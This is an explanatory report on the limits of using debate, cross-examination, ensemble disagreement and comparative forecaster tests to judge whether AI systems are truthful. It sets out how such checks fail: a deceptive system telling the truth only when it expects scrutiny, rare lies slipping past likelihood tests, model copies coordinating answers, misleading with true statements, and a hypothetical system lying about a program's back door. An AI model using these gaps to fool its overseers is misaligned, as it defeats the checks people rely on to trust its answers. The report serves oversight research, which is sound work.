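# Limits of pitting AI systems against each other as evidence that either is truthful

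## What does it mean to test one AI system against another?

Comparative testing is a way of overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. An overseer asks two or more systems, or several copies of one system, the same question, then either has them criticize each other's answers or looks for conflicts among the answers. The overseer hopes this will reveal flaws they would have missed. The approach is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can keep control of a stronger system.

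*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. An AI agent carries out a research project in the quantitative social sciences and hands over a paper with its code. The agent has made many choices that its instructions didn't cover, and it may have broken unwritten rules, such as the rule against computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the whole project, but a second system of equal skill might find the bad step, and the expert could then check only that step.

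### Debate, cross-examination and disagreement

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the best-known method. In a debate, two systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a judge picks the winner. The judge is a person, or a weaker model standing in for one. Each system plays only to win. In their everyday example the question is where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange runs on until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, so the judge rules on a narrow point about passports and never has to survey the world's destinations. All of this rests on an empirical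 claim, that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. (Some researchers also use "debate" for several models that discuss a question in rounds and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps the two apart, and here the word always implies a judge.)

Cross-examination questions a system about a statement it has already made. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, added it to debate after trials with human debaters, in which the dishonest side kept reinterpreting its earlier words to avoid being caught. A debater can question several copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with one another. Alice might ask two copies of Bob whether the two weeks include the wait for an appointment. If their answers conflict, she can show the conflict to the judge, who needs no knowledge of passports to see it. Cross-examination can also be used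 outside debate. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one language model questions another about a factual claim to look for inconsistencies. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that turns a model's explanation of its answer into yes-or-no questions, each with the reply that a consistent model would give.

Ensemble disagreement doesn't require the models to argue. The traveller asks five models how long expedited service takes. If four answer two weeks and one answers six, the traveller has a reason to check before booking. If all five answer two weeks, there is no warning, even if they all took the figure from the same outdated web page. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a version that takes less computation, in which a second model reads the first one's answer and a low probability for the wording counts as a warning. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza,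 Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far to trust each member of an ensemble from the pattern of agreement and disagreement, without an answer key.

Measuring what a rival adds requires a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual comparison, consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge questions a single expert who argues for one of two answers, and chance decides whether that answer is the correct one. In their experiment, human experts argued about short stories that the judges could not read, and judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Consultancy is a harsh baseline because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats "open" consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer, as the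 cleaner comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy.

### What a win could mean

Suppose Bob wins the vacation debate. The traveller might conclude that Bali beat Alaska, that Bali is the right place to go, or that Bob is a system worth believing in future. People easily confuse these conclusions, though each is stronger than the one before.

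Testing one AI system against another can show only which did better, and sometimes not even that. If one system recommends Alaska to a traveller and the other recommends Bali, Bali can win even though both are poor choices. Irving and colleagues consider what happens if Alice, the system that recommended Alaska, responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii. They say Alice should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. This rule is sensible for training because it rewards a system for opening with its best answer, but if neither system opens with Hawaii, the traveller never hears a proper case for it.

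The answer that wins a debate may not be correct. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, therefore score a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. Experimenters can compute this score because they know the correct answers. The 84% success rate in the short-story debates is a score of this kind. It applies to questions without known answers only to the extent that the questions, debaters and judges resemble those in the experiment.

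The claim about Bob's future statements, by contrast, concerns a lasting property of the system. To establish it, an overseer would have to certify the system by showing that it meets an absolute standard, however its rivals perform. The philosopher Alvin Goldman found the same difficulty with human experts. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) describes a man named Jones who avoids a few of the many false beliefs that people around him hold about some subject. Jones is more accurate than his neighbours but is not an expert, because expertise also requires a substantial body of true beliefs. Theorems about rival forecasters similarly show that some tests can rank two experts without certifying either.

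According to Goldman, if one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none, a layperson who cannot assess the rebuttals may still take this as a sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls the sign non-conclusive and warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes how anyone who hears experts disagree must choose between assessing the issue and assessing the reliability of the people testifying. A debate judge starts with the issue and needs a further inference to reach a conclusion about the speaker's reliability.

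In many debate experiments, the result cannot favour one system over another. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* notes that the two debaters are usually the same underlying model, and it labels whichever side defends the correct answer "honest". When the "honest" side wins, the result is evidence about the answer and the judge, but not about which system is more truthful, because the same model has both won and lost. Honest play also doesn't rule out other misbehaviour. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines debaters that follow the rules but still disclose information in the transcript that they should not.

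### Honest, informed and truthful

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions. A system is honest if it asserts only what it believes, and truthful if it asserts no falsehoods, whatever it believes. The paper calls a system "undeluded" if it believes only what is true. This report uses "informed" instead, though the forecasting theorems use that word more narrowly, to mean knowing the true probabilities. A system that is both honest and informed is truthful, because it asserts only what it believes and everything it believes is true.

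Neither honesty nor knowledge is enough alone. Bob could honestly repeat an outdated processing time and be wrong, or know that the service takes six weeks and lie that it takes two. Bob could also believe the service takes six weeks, say two in order to win, and happen to be right. Ignorance and deceit can together produce a true answer, which is a good reason to treat truthfulness as a property of a system over many answers. Evans and colleagues add that a system that believes nothing and asserts nothing meets all three definitions, so the standards mean little unless the system also has to be useful.

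They prefer truthfulness as the standard for AI, partly because an inspector can check a statement against the world without determining what a machine believes. They also worry that if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system could earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

Both definitions allow a debater to deceive by saying only true things, which matters a good deal in debate. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) retells an old example in which John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary has asserted nothing false and nothing she disbelieves, yet most people would call her dishonest. The paper proposes a wider definition, on which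 an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other person good reason for trust. That is probably closer to what an overseer wants, but it is much harder to test, and the narrow definition still applies here. A debater who misleads with well-chosen truths therefore counts as honest and truthful, and the judge has to deal with the misleading arguments.

Researchers can measure honesty and accuracy separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first puts a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact. It then asks the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. The model is scored on whether its statement under pressure contradicts that belief. Among the leading models of early 2025, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although highly capable ones tended to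 get over 70% of the facts right when asked neutrally. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty (−0.60). These levels have since changed considerably. *Smarter Models Lie Less* reports a 95% non-lying rate for Claude 4 Sonnet in its thinking mode, though this score counts an evasive reply as not lying. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records fewer hallucinations in frontier models alongside distinct incidents of strategic dishonesty, which suggests that accuracy and honesty can still change separately.

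### How far a win should move the overseer

Suppose two systems, A and B, are each either honest or deceptive. This gives four possible combinations, whose prior probabilities depend on how common honest systems are. Suppose also that when exactly one system is honest, the judge picks it 90% of the time. When both are honest or both are deceptive, the judge has no basis for choosing and picks at random.

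| State | Prior if each is honest with probability 0.5 | Prior if each is honest with probability 0.1 | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Only A honest | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Only B honest | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Both deceptive | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

By symmetry, A has a 0.5 chance of winning. With the first set of priors, the chance that A is honest and wins is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.35. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.70, so a win raises A's probability of honesty from 0.5 to 0.70. With the second set, the same steps give 0.086 / 0.5 = 0.172, up from 0.1. A is still probably deceptive after winning in this second case, even though the judge is as good as in the first.

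Both priors assume that the two systems' types are independent. If the systems are always of the same type, only the first and last rows remain. A wins half the time in each, so a win doesn't change the probability that A is truthful.

The winner's probability of honesty rises by the chance that exactly one system is honest, multiplied by the amount by which the judge's accuracy on such pairs exceeds one half. In the three cases above, the rise is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072, and zero. If one honest system in five is badly informed, and the judge can't tell which, then the winner in the first case has a 0.70 probability of being honest but only a 0.56 probability of being both honest and informed.

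The calculation rests on four assumptions, the most visible of which is a reliable judge. With the 84% accuracy from the short-story debates instead of 90%, the 0.70 falls to 0.67, and at 50%, winning doesn't make a system more likely to be honest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate improved the accuracy of human judges but gave weaker language models no comparable gain in most settings. The result also depends on how many systems are honest to begin with. If only one in ten is, the winner has just a 0.19 probability of being honest, even with a perfect judge.

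A win would be better evidence of honesty if one of the two systems were guaranteed to be honest and able to make its case, which is the one-honest assumption. If the overseer knows that exactly one system is honest, the probability that the winner is honest rises to 0.90. Barnes and colleagues instructed their judges to assume that exactly one player was trying to be helpful and make true claims, which was true by design in their experiments. Nobody can truthfully give that instruction about two systems whose honesty is unknown. With the second set of priors, both systems are deceptive in 81% of contests, and the judge still names a winner in those contests.

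Independence is a matter of degree, and systems with similar training data and methods may well be honest or deceptive together. Suppose each system is honest with probability 0.5, but one is honest and the other deceptive only one time in five. A win then raises the probability that the winner is honest to 0.58, compared with 0.70 if the systems were independent. Ensembles similarly need their models' errors to be independent, because agreement conflates joint correctness with shared error, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) put it in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Goldman uses the example of a guru and his followers to argue that a second believer adds no evidence if he would agree with the first just as readily were the claim false. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs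 an illegitimate assumption.

The figure of 90% implicitly relies on the last assumption, limited deception, which is that a deceptive system gives itself away somehow, through a weaker argument or an answer that fails under questioning. If a system argues for the correct answer whenever it expects scrutiny and deceives only at other times, the judge has nothing to detect. The judge's accuracy at telling honest systems from deceptive ones then falls to 50%, and the win is no evidence of honesty, even though every answer the judge heard may have been correct.

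## What do tests of rival forecasters prove?

Economists and statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the next day's weather takes the place of the judge. Every evening a forecaster announces a probability of rain. A tester who knows no meteorology tries to work out from the forecasts and the weather whether the forecaster knows anything. Pomatto (2021) describes the two types of forecaster that this literature usually considers. An informed forecaster knows the true probabilities and reports them, while an uninformed one doesn't know them and announces whatever will pass the test. These definitions make informed forecasters honest and leave out anyone who knows the truth and lies about it.

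Any sequence of yes-or-no events could replace rain. The tester has no prior opinion about how the weather behaves, and usually requires only that a test almost never fail an informed forecaster.

### A forecaster tested alone

The obvious test is calibration. The tester takes all the days on which the forecaster gave a 40% chance of rain, checks that it rained on about 40% of them, and does the same for every other forecast. Dawid proved in 1982 that an informed forecaster passes this test in the long run. But some unhelpful forecasters also pass. Where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every evening is calibrated, even though the forecasts never distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

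That forecaster at least knows the local climate. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster doesn't need even that to be calibrated. Suppose Daniel knows nothing about the weather but can use a random device to choose his forecasts. According to *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009), the 1998 result means that he can be calibrated, with probability one, on every possible sequence of rainy and dry days.

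Daniel needs the random device because, for any fixed rule, some sequences of weather make its forecasts miscalibrated. If it rains whenever the rule gives a forecast below 50% and stays dry otherwise, the low forecasts are always too low and the high ones always too high. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses such sequences to prove that a forecaster who doesn't randomize is calibrated on only a small set of the possible sequences. If Daniel draws his forecast at random each evening, the weather can't be chosen to make it wrong in this way, because nothing that happened before the draw reveals the result.

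One simple way to randomize uses only his own record. Daniel restricts his forecasts to multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%, and for each one he tracks how many more rainy days there have been than the forecast implied. Suppose he has forecast 40% on ten days, of which five were rainy (one too many), and 50% on ten days, of which three were rainy (two too few). He now says 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. Rain would worsen the 40% record if he said 40% and improve the 50% record if he said 50%, while a dry day would do the reverse. If each change is weighted by the size of the error it affects, these odds make the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel, whatever the weather does. Daniel can always find either a forecast with no error or two neighbouring forecasts with opposite errors, because it can't rain too rarely for a forecast of 0% or too often for a forecast of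 100%. Over many days the average gap between his forecasts and the observed frequencies becomes small, and a finer list of forecasts makes it smaller still, even though he never learns anything about tomorrow's weather.

Sandroni proved in 2003 that a very broad class of tests shares calibration's weakness. His theorem covers tests that use only the forecasts actually made and the weather that followed, and that pass an informed forecaster within a fixed number of days. Olszewski and Sandroni sketch the reasoning behind results of this kind in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008). They treat the test as a game between Daniel, who wants to pass, and an adversary who wants him to fail and chooses the process that generates the weather.

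Let V(P, ζ) be the probability that Daniel passes when the true process is P and he uses the lottery ζ to choose what to announce. If the adversary had to choose P first and tell Daniel, Daniel could announce P and pass with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the small chance that the test fails an informed forecaster. Under certain conditions, by the minimax theorem of game theory, a player who can randomize loses almost nothing by having to move first. A test with a fixed deadline meets those conditions. So for any δ > 0, however small, there is a single lottery ζ for which V(P, ζ) is at least 1 − ε − δ for every process P. The lottery depends only on the test, so Daniel can use it without knowing anything about the weather.

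Choosing the process at random doesn't help the adversary, because a random choice among weather processes is itself a weather process. The tester has promised to pass anyone who describes the true process correctly.

Suppose a tester runs a one-day test and accepts a 10% risk of failing an informed forecaster. If the true chance of rain is 50%, an informed forecaster will say 50%. The tester can't fail that forecast when it rains, because she would then fail an informed forecaster half the time. She can't fail it when it stays dry for the same reason. Daniel can therefore be certain of passing if he says 50%, whatever he knows about the weather.

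Some tests avoid this by asking for a complete theory in advance, including what the forecaster would predict after weather that never occurs. In *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show that some tests can't be reliably passed by an uninformed forecaster, but that such tests must use predictions contingent on data not yet observed. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, they construct a test that every lottery fails on almost all sequences, in a topological sense of "almost all". The practical gain is small, however. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, they prove that under any test that seldom fails informed forecasters, Daniel can pick any number of days, such as a million, and be very likely to avoid rejection for that long. The encouraging result also reverses when "almost all" is defined by probability. For any probability distribution over weather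 sequences, Daniel can make rejection unlikely on a set of sequences whose total probability is as close to one as he wishes.

The known ways to stop an uninformed forecaster from passing a test require extra assumptions, such as a restricted class of permissible theories, a limit on the forecaster's computing power, or a tester with prior beliefs about the process. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) takes the last approach. Without such an assumption, a good record is weak evidence of knowledge if the forecaster knew the test in advance and had a reason to pass it. The theorems show that an uninformed forecaster could pass, but they don't imply that a calibrated weather service is uninformed.

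### The likelihood test

The situation changes when an informed forecaster, Clara, competes with Daniel. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) proposed a simple way to compare two forecasters. Each day, the tester records the probability each forecaster gave to what actually happened. The tester then multiplies each forecaster's probabilities together, and the forecaster with the higher product wins.

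Suppose that over three days Clara gives rain probabilities of 80%, 70% and 20%, while Daniel says 50% each time. It rains on the first two days but not the third. The probabilities Clara gave to the actual weather multiply to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448, and Daniel's multiply to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Clara leads by about 3.6 to 1.

As Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) summarize the guarantee in *On comparison of expert*, if one forecaster knows the true process and the other doesn't, then either the test identifies the informed one or the uninformed one's forecasts end up close to the informed one's. The test requires no prior knowledge of the weather and no predictions about weather that never occurs. For any desired precision, there is a fixed number of days, the same for every process and every strategy, such that Daniel is unlikely to win unless he was close to the truth on all but that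 many days.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 50% every day, and Clara says 50% while Daniel says 60%. A rainy day multiplies the ratio of his product to hers by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the average multiplier is 1. Changing his forecast wouldn't help Daniel, because if the true chance is p, Clara says p and he says q, the average is still p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1. So no forecast lets Daniel expect to gain on Clara, and the probability that he is ever ahead by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20.

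He also can't keep the ratio from falling while he disagrees with her. A rainy day and a dry day together multiply it by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it falls 4% over each such pair. After 100 days, 50 of them rainy, the ratio is 0.13, and after 200 days, 100 of them rainy, it is 0.017. Al-Najjar and Weinstein get their fixed time from a theorem of Fudenberg and Levine about how quickly such ratios fall when they keep moving.

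The minimax argument doesn't apply here because, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain, an informed rival removes one of its steps. Suppose someone has tossed a coin for each day of the year, and the chance of rain is 90% on "heads" days and 10% on "tails" days. To a tester who sees only Daniel's forecasts and the weather, this looks the same as a 50% chance every day, so Daniel can say 50% throughout and the tester has to pass him. But Clara knows how each toss came out. If the likelier weather occurs on nine of ten days, her product is about 40 times Daniel's. Daniel's forecast was correct for someone who hadn't seen the tosses, but the comparison shows that Clara had information he lacked.

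If Daniel comes close to Clara, a tester who only wants good forecasts loses little by choosing him, because forecasts close to the truth are nearly as useful as the truth. But the tester has more reason to worry if the goal is to learn which forecaster to trust on a new kind of question. Daniel might have been lucky, or the probabilities might change so slowly that he can copy Clara's forecast from the previous day.

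The guarantee also permits a limited number of large departures from the truth. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probabilities as well as Clara does and agrees with her every day except one, when the chance of rain is 60% and he says 40%. There is a 40% chance that the day stays dry, in which case he moves ahead of Clara and stays ahead from then on. Repeated lies of this size would eventually put him behind, but the result may not reveal an occasional one. This matters for AI systems because the lie an overseer fears may be rare.

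### Cross-calibration

Feinberg and Stewart independently developed a different comparison, the cross-calibration test, which groups days by both forecasts at once. For instance, the tester takes all the days on which one forecaster said 40% and the other said 30%, and checks how often it rained. The frequency can't match both forecasts, so if this disagreement recurs forever, at least one forecaster must fail.

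The test can expose a forecaster who would pass an ordinary calibration test. Suppose Daniel forecasts a 40% chance of rain on 200 days and it rains on 80 of them, so he is perfectly calibrated. On 100 of those days Clara says 30% and it rains 30 times, and on the other 100 she says 50% and it rains 50 times. When the tester splits the days by Clara's forecasts, she is right in both groups, while Daniel is ten points off in both because his 40% is an average over two kinds of days that she could tell apart.

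Feinberg and Stewart prove that an informed forecaster passes with probability one, whatever the rivals do. When an informed forecaster takes part, an uninformed one fails with probability one for all true processes outside a topologically small set. They call the set small in the sense that no finite amount of data could establish that the process belongs to it. Even ordinary processes can form a small set. Those in which the chance of rain is the same every day do, and Daniel will generally pass on them by announcing the frequency of rain so far. The test also has no fixed deadline, which is a disadvantage compared with the likelihood test. It exposes Daniel in finite time, but how long that takes depends on the process and on his strategy.

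The main advantage of a cross-calibration test is that it can fail both forecasters when neither is informed, whereas a likelihood test still puts one ahead unless they tie. Informed forecasters pass a cross-calibration test with probability one, so a failure is evidence that the forecaster lacked the true probabilities, regardless of how the rival did. However, passing does not show that a forecaster had them.

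Passing doesn't show that a forecaster is informed. If Daniel knows the strategies of all his rivals, he can find a lottery that passes against them on every sequence, because once the rivals' strategies are fixed, the test is a test of a single forecaster. At best, a tester can make all but one of the uninformed forecasters fail. Feinberg and Stewart achieve this with a stricter version of the test, in which the ranges that count as matching each forecast don't share endpoints. Whatever strategies two or more uninformed forecasters use, at most one of them passes, except on a small set of weather sequences.

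The proof starts from the fact that two forecasters can both pass the strict test only if their forecasts match on all but finitely many days. Forecasters who randomize separately can't keep agreeing unless both become almost predictable. Each is then following what amounts to a fixed rule, and fixed rules are calibrated on few sequences. The strict test also fails some informed forecasters. If the true probability rises towards the upper end of a range without reaching it, the observed frequency can converge to that endpoint, which belongs to the next range, so a forecaster who announced the true probability every day fails.

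### What a comparison can and cannot rank

These two tests behave differently enough to raise the question of what a tester should want from a comparison. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, answer it with three axioms. Their tests give Clara a score between 0 and 1 after each day and give Daniel 1 minus that score, so 0.5 means the tester has no basis for choosing between them.

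**Anonymous** means that the score depends only on the forecasts and the weather. If Clara and Daniel exchanged forecasts, they would exchange scores.

**Error-free** means that a forecaster who believes her own forecasts should not expect the test to favour her rival strongly. For any ε below one half, the probability under Clara's forecasts that her score settles below ε must be at most ε/(1 − ε) times the probability under Daniel's. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 1/9, so if Clara is right, her score has at most a 1 in 9 chance of settling below 0.1.

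A **reasonable** test responds to evidence. If some weather pattern is much more likely under Daniel's forecasts than under Clara's, then there must be some chance, according to his forecasts, that the pattern occurs and he scores well. This axiom rules out a test that returns 0.5 every day, which is error-free but useless.

One score satisfies all three. Let f be the product of the probabilities that Clara gave to the actual weather, and g the same product for Daniel. Clara's score is f/(f + g), which in the three-day example above is 0.448/(0.448 + 0.125), or about 0.78. By Bayes' rule, this is also the probability that Clara's forecasts are the true ones, if the tester starts by assuming that either Clara or Daniel is exactly right and that each is equally likely to be. The score therefore doesn't allow for the possibility that both are wrong.

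A test that picks whoever has the higher product is anonymous and reasonable but not error-free, as Kavaler and Smorodinsky show with two forecasters. Suppose Clara gives a 90% chance of rain on the first day, Daniel gives 100%, and their forecasts are identical after that. If Clara is right, it rains on the first day with probability 90%. When it does, Daniel leads by 1/0.9, or about 1.11 to 1, and keeps that lead forever, so the test picks the wrong forecaster nine times out of ten. In those cases, the score f/(f + g) gives Clara 0.47, which reflects how little the tester has learned.

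An ideal test would settle on the informed forecaster with probability one whenever the two forecasters differ. The same example shows why no such test exists. Clara and Daniel agree after the first day, so later weather can't help separate them. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that an ideal test is possible for a class of forecasters only if any two of them, in the long run, expect entirely different sequences of weather. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain and another who always gives 60% meet this condition, because their forecasts imply different long-run frequencies of rain. In their earlier paper, where a test can return only "first", "second" or "undecided", they similarly prove that an error-free test must sometimes remain undecided.

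The score is nearly unique, because any other anonymous and reasonable test either converges to the same scores or violates the error-free axiom for some pair of forecasters. The test is also fast. For any chosen margin, there is a fixed number K, independent of the weather process and the forecasts, such that with high probability either the two forecasts differ by more than the margin on at most K days or the informed forecaster's score is close to 1.

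Kavaler and Smorodinsky state that their test compares forecasters and doesn't evaluate whether either is correct. In their example, a fair coin decides whether it rains. One forecaster always says 60% and the other always says 10%, so both are wrong.

Suppose that 20 days pass and it rains on 10 of them. The 60% forecaster's product is 0.6¹⁰ × 0.4¹⁰ = 0.24¹⁰, and the 10% forecaster's is 0.1¹⁰ × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.09¹⁰. The ratio is (0.24/0.09)¹⁰, or about 18,000 to 1 in favour of the 60% forecaster. A tester who took the score as the probability of being right would be almost certain that rain has a 60% chance. The same forecasts, in the same weather, would have earned very different scores against other rivals:

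| Rival's forecast every day | Likelihood ratio in favour of the 60% forecaster | Score of the 60% forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18,184 to 1 | 0.9999 |
| 30% | 3.8 to 1 | 0.79 |
| 40% | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 50% (correct) | 0.66 to 1 | 0.40 |

Most of the 18,000 comes from the rival's weakness. In the last row, an informed forecaster leads by only 1.5 to 1 after 20 days, so even a test that included one would be slow to reveal the truth. More data would increase the lead over the 10% forecaster without making the 60% forecast any more accurate.

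The ranking is still useful to someone who has to follow one of the two, because they would do better with the 60% forecaster. Kavaler and Smorodinsky argue that people often face this choice. But their axioms don't guarantee this ranking. Under their uniqueness theorem, two tests are equivalent if they converge to the same scores with probability one according to each forecaster. A forecaster who always says 60% gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of 50%, and so does one who always says 10%. Two tests could therefore satisfy every axiom and still give opposite rankings in the weather that actually occurs. When both forecasters are wrong, justifying the likelihood ratio requires an argument beyond the axioms.

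A tester could also check each forecaster against the weather separately. The forecaster who always says 60% would fail a calibration test in the long run, because it rains on only half the days. But an uninformed forecaster can pass by randomizing as Daniel did.

### When nobody is informed

The guarantee for the likelihood test assumes that one of the two forecasters is informed. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, call this a strong assumption. The guarantee depends heavily on it, because a tester who knows that an informed forecaster is present only has to decide which one it is. If both forecasters are uninformed, one of them still wins unless they tie. Feinberg and Stewart point out that, because the test is comparative, it cannot prevent joint manipulation when all the forecasters choose their forecasts strategically.

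In *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*, Sandroni and Olszewski (2009) studied whether comparative tests in general can expose uninformed forecasters. According to Barreras and Riascos, the paper shows that two uninformed experts can independently pass a comparative test, even when the tester has infinitely many observations. This is discouraging because the two don't need to conspire. The result is probably consistent with the strict cross-calibration test, which at most one uninformed forecaster can usually pass, because the strict test sometimes fails informed forecasters. Impossibility results of this kind usually concern tests that don't. A tester who wants to catch uninformed forecasters working separately may have to accept failing some informed ones.

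Another weakness of the strict test is its assumption that the forecasters can't correlate their random choices. Without this assumption, Feinberg and Stewart write, uninformed forecasters "could act as one and manipulate the test". Daniel and a second uninformed forecaster could easily do this by using a shared random device to make the same calibrated forecasts every day. The tester would never see them disagree, so grouping the days by both forecasts would give the same groups as grouping them by one. Cross-calibration would then reduce to ordinary calibration, a test Daniel already knows how to pass.

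Feinberg and Stewart suggest that forecasters who could collude might not want to if the tester gave them suitable incentives. Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that relies on the forecasters' uncertainty about each other. It uses the Brier score, which measures how close a forecast came to the outcome. Each forecaster receives their own score minus the rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed forecaster can expect at least the bonus, because nobody has a better expected score than someone who reports the true probabilities. Suppose Daniel thinks the chance of rain could be either 20% or 80%. If he says 50% and his rival knows which is right, he can expect to score 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 worse than the rival, so with a bonus of 0.10 he expects to lose 0.08. Any other forecast does worse in one of the two cases, and randomizing doesn't help, so Daniel declines the contract if he judges it by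 its worst case.

This works with a single day of weather, and the tester doesn't have to know that an informed forecaster is present, as long as Daniel fears that one might be. But the worst-case rule makes him very cautious. If he thought there was one chance in ten that his rival was informed, and expected to do no worse than an uninformed rival, he would accept and make money on average. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge that uninformed experts with identical forecasts can always get a positive payment. If two such forecasters agree to say 50%, their scores cancel and each collects the bonus.

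These results leave an overseer of AI systems with two conditions to meet, even on questions whose outcomes eventually become known. First, at least one of the systems must know the answer and report it. This adds knowledge to the one-honest assumption from the first section, because an honest but badly informed system gives the other nothing accurate to compete against. Second, the systems must not coordinate what they say. People who want to coordinate have to arrange it, but two copies of one AI model have the same training and may answer a question the same way without communicating. When their answers share a source, the overseer has something closer to Daniel's shared device than to two separate forecasters.

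## What replaces the outcome when nobody can check the answer?

Every test in the previous section requires the tester to find out whether it rained. Without that, the tester has only the forecasts. If Clara says 80% and Daniel says 50%, any rule that picks a winner from those two numbers alone would pick the same winner whether or not it rained. An overseer has the same problem when two AI systems disagree about whether a program contains a well-hidden back door, or whether a research plan will produce useful results in thirty years. Debate uses a judge's verdict in place of the outcome. Economists have worked out other substitutes, which rely less on anyone's judgement of the question itself.

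Besides the missing outcome, answering an overseer differs from forecasting rain in that the one answering may know the truth and lie about it, a case the theorems leave out. Suppose Clara knows there is an 80% chance that a program has a back door, but says 20% because she wants someone to install it. If outcomes arrived often enough, such lies would lower her score on a test, but the score wouldn't distinguish them from ignorance. A good record would show that she knew the answers and chose to give them on those questions, but not what she will do when she has more to gain from lying.

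The theorems also rely on long records, while an overseer may face one decisive question, such as whether to run that program on a hospital's computers. If Clara gives an 80% chance of rain, Daniel gives 50%, and it rains, the outcome favors Clara by only 1.6 to 1. A tester who was sure that one of them was right, but had no idea which, would now give Clara a 62% chance of being right. A record on other questions helps only if the system treats the decisive question the same way, and a deceptive system that can tell which answers people will check has a reason to treat that question differently.

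### Contracts that need one outcome

Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that pays the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores plus a small bonus. The tester doesn't need a long record, because she learns what she needs when an informed forecaster signs and a very cautious uninformed one refuses. The single outcome only settles the payment.

The same idea works when both forecasters are partly informed. Suppose one is sure the chance of rain is between 65% and 75%, and the other is sure only that it is between 20% and 80%. Each would report the middle of their range. If the rival knew the exact probability, the first could expect to score at most 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 worse, and the second at most 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 worse. With a bonus of 0.05, only the first accepts.

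"Better informed" here only means having a narrower range, and the proof doesn't require the true probability to lie inside it. If the true chance of rain is 20%, the first forecaster still accepts and says 70%, while the one who would have said 50% stays away. The contract therefore selects for confidence and can favor a system that is confidently wrong. The tester also has to fit the bonus to what each pair of forecasters considers plausible. Barreras and Riascos suggest asking them, but a forecaster who wanted the contract could exaggerate his uncertainty to get a larger bonus.

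The contract gives a forecaster only a limited incentive to be honest. A forecaster who knows that the chance of rain is 80% but reports 20% loses 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 in expected score. If the lie brings in more than that from elsewhere, the forecaster does better by lying.

### When only the chosen option has a result

Many decisions reveal only the result of the option chosen. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies a decision maker who picks an option in each round while an adviser recommends one. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more, and an observer wants to find out which. The observer sees both choices but only the result of the decision maker's. Babichenko has governments and oppositions in mind, but an AI agent whose actions a second system criticizes is in much the same position, because the overseer sees the result of the agent's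 action and never the result of the critic's alternative.

If a decision maker and an adviser each name only the option they think best, it can be impossible to tell which of them knows more. Suppose a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 1 or 3. When the decision maker chooses the safe option and the adviser recommends the risky one, nobody sees what the risky option would have paid. Babichenko constructs two situations, one in which the adviser knows more and one in which the decision maker does, that produce the same choices, recommendations and results with identical frequencies.

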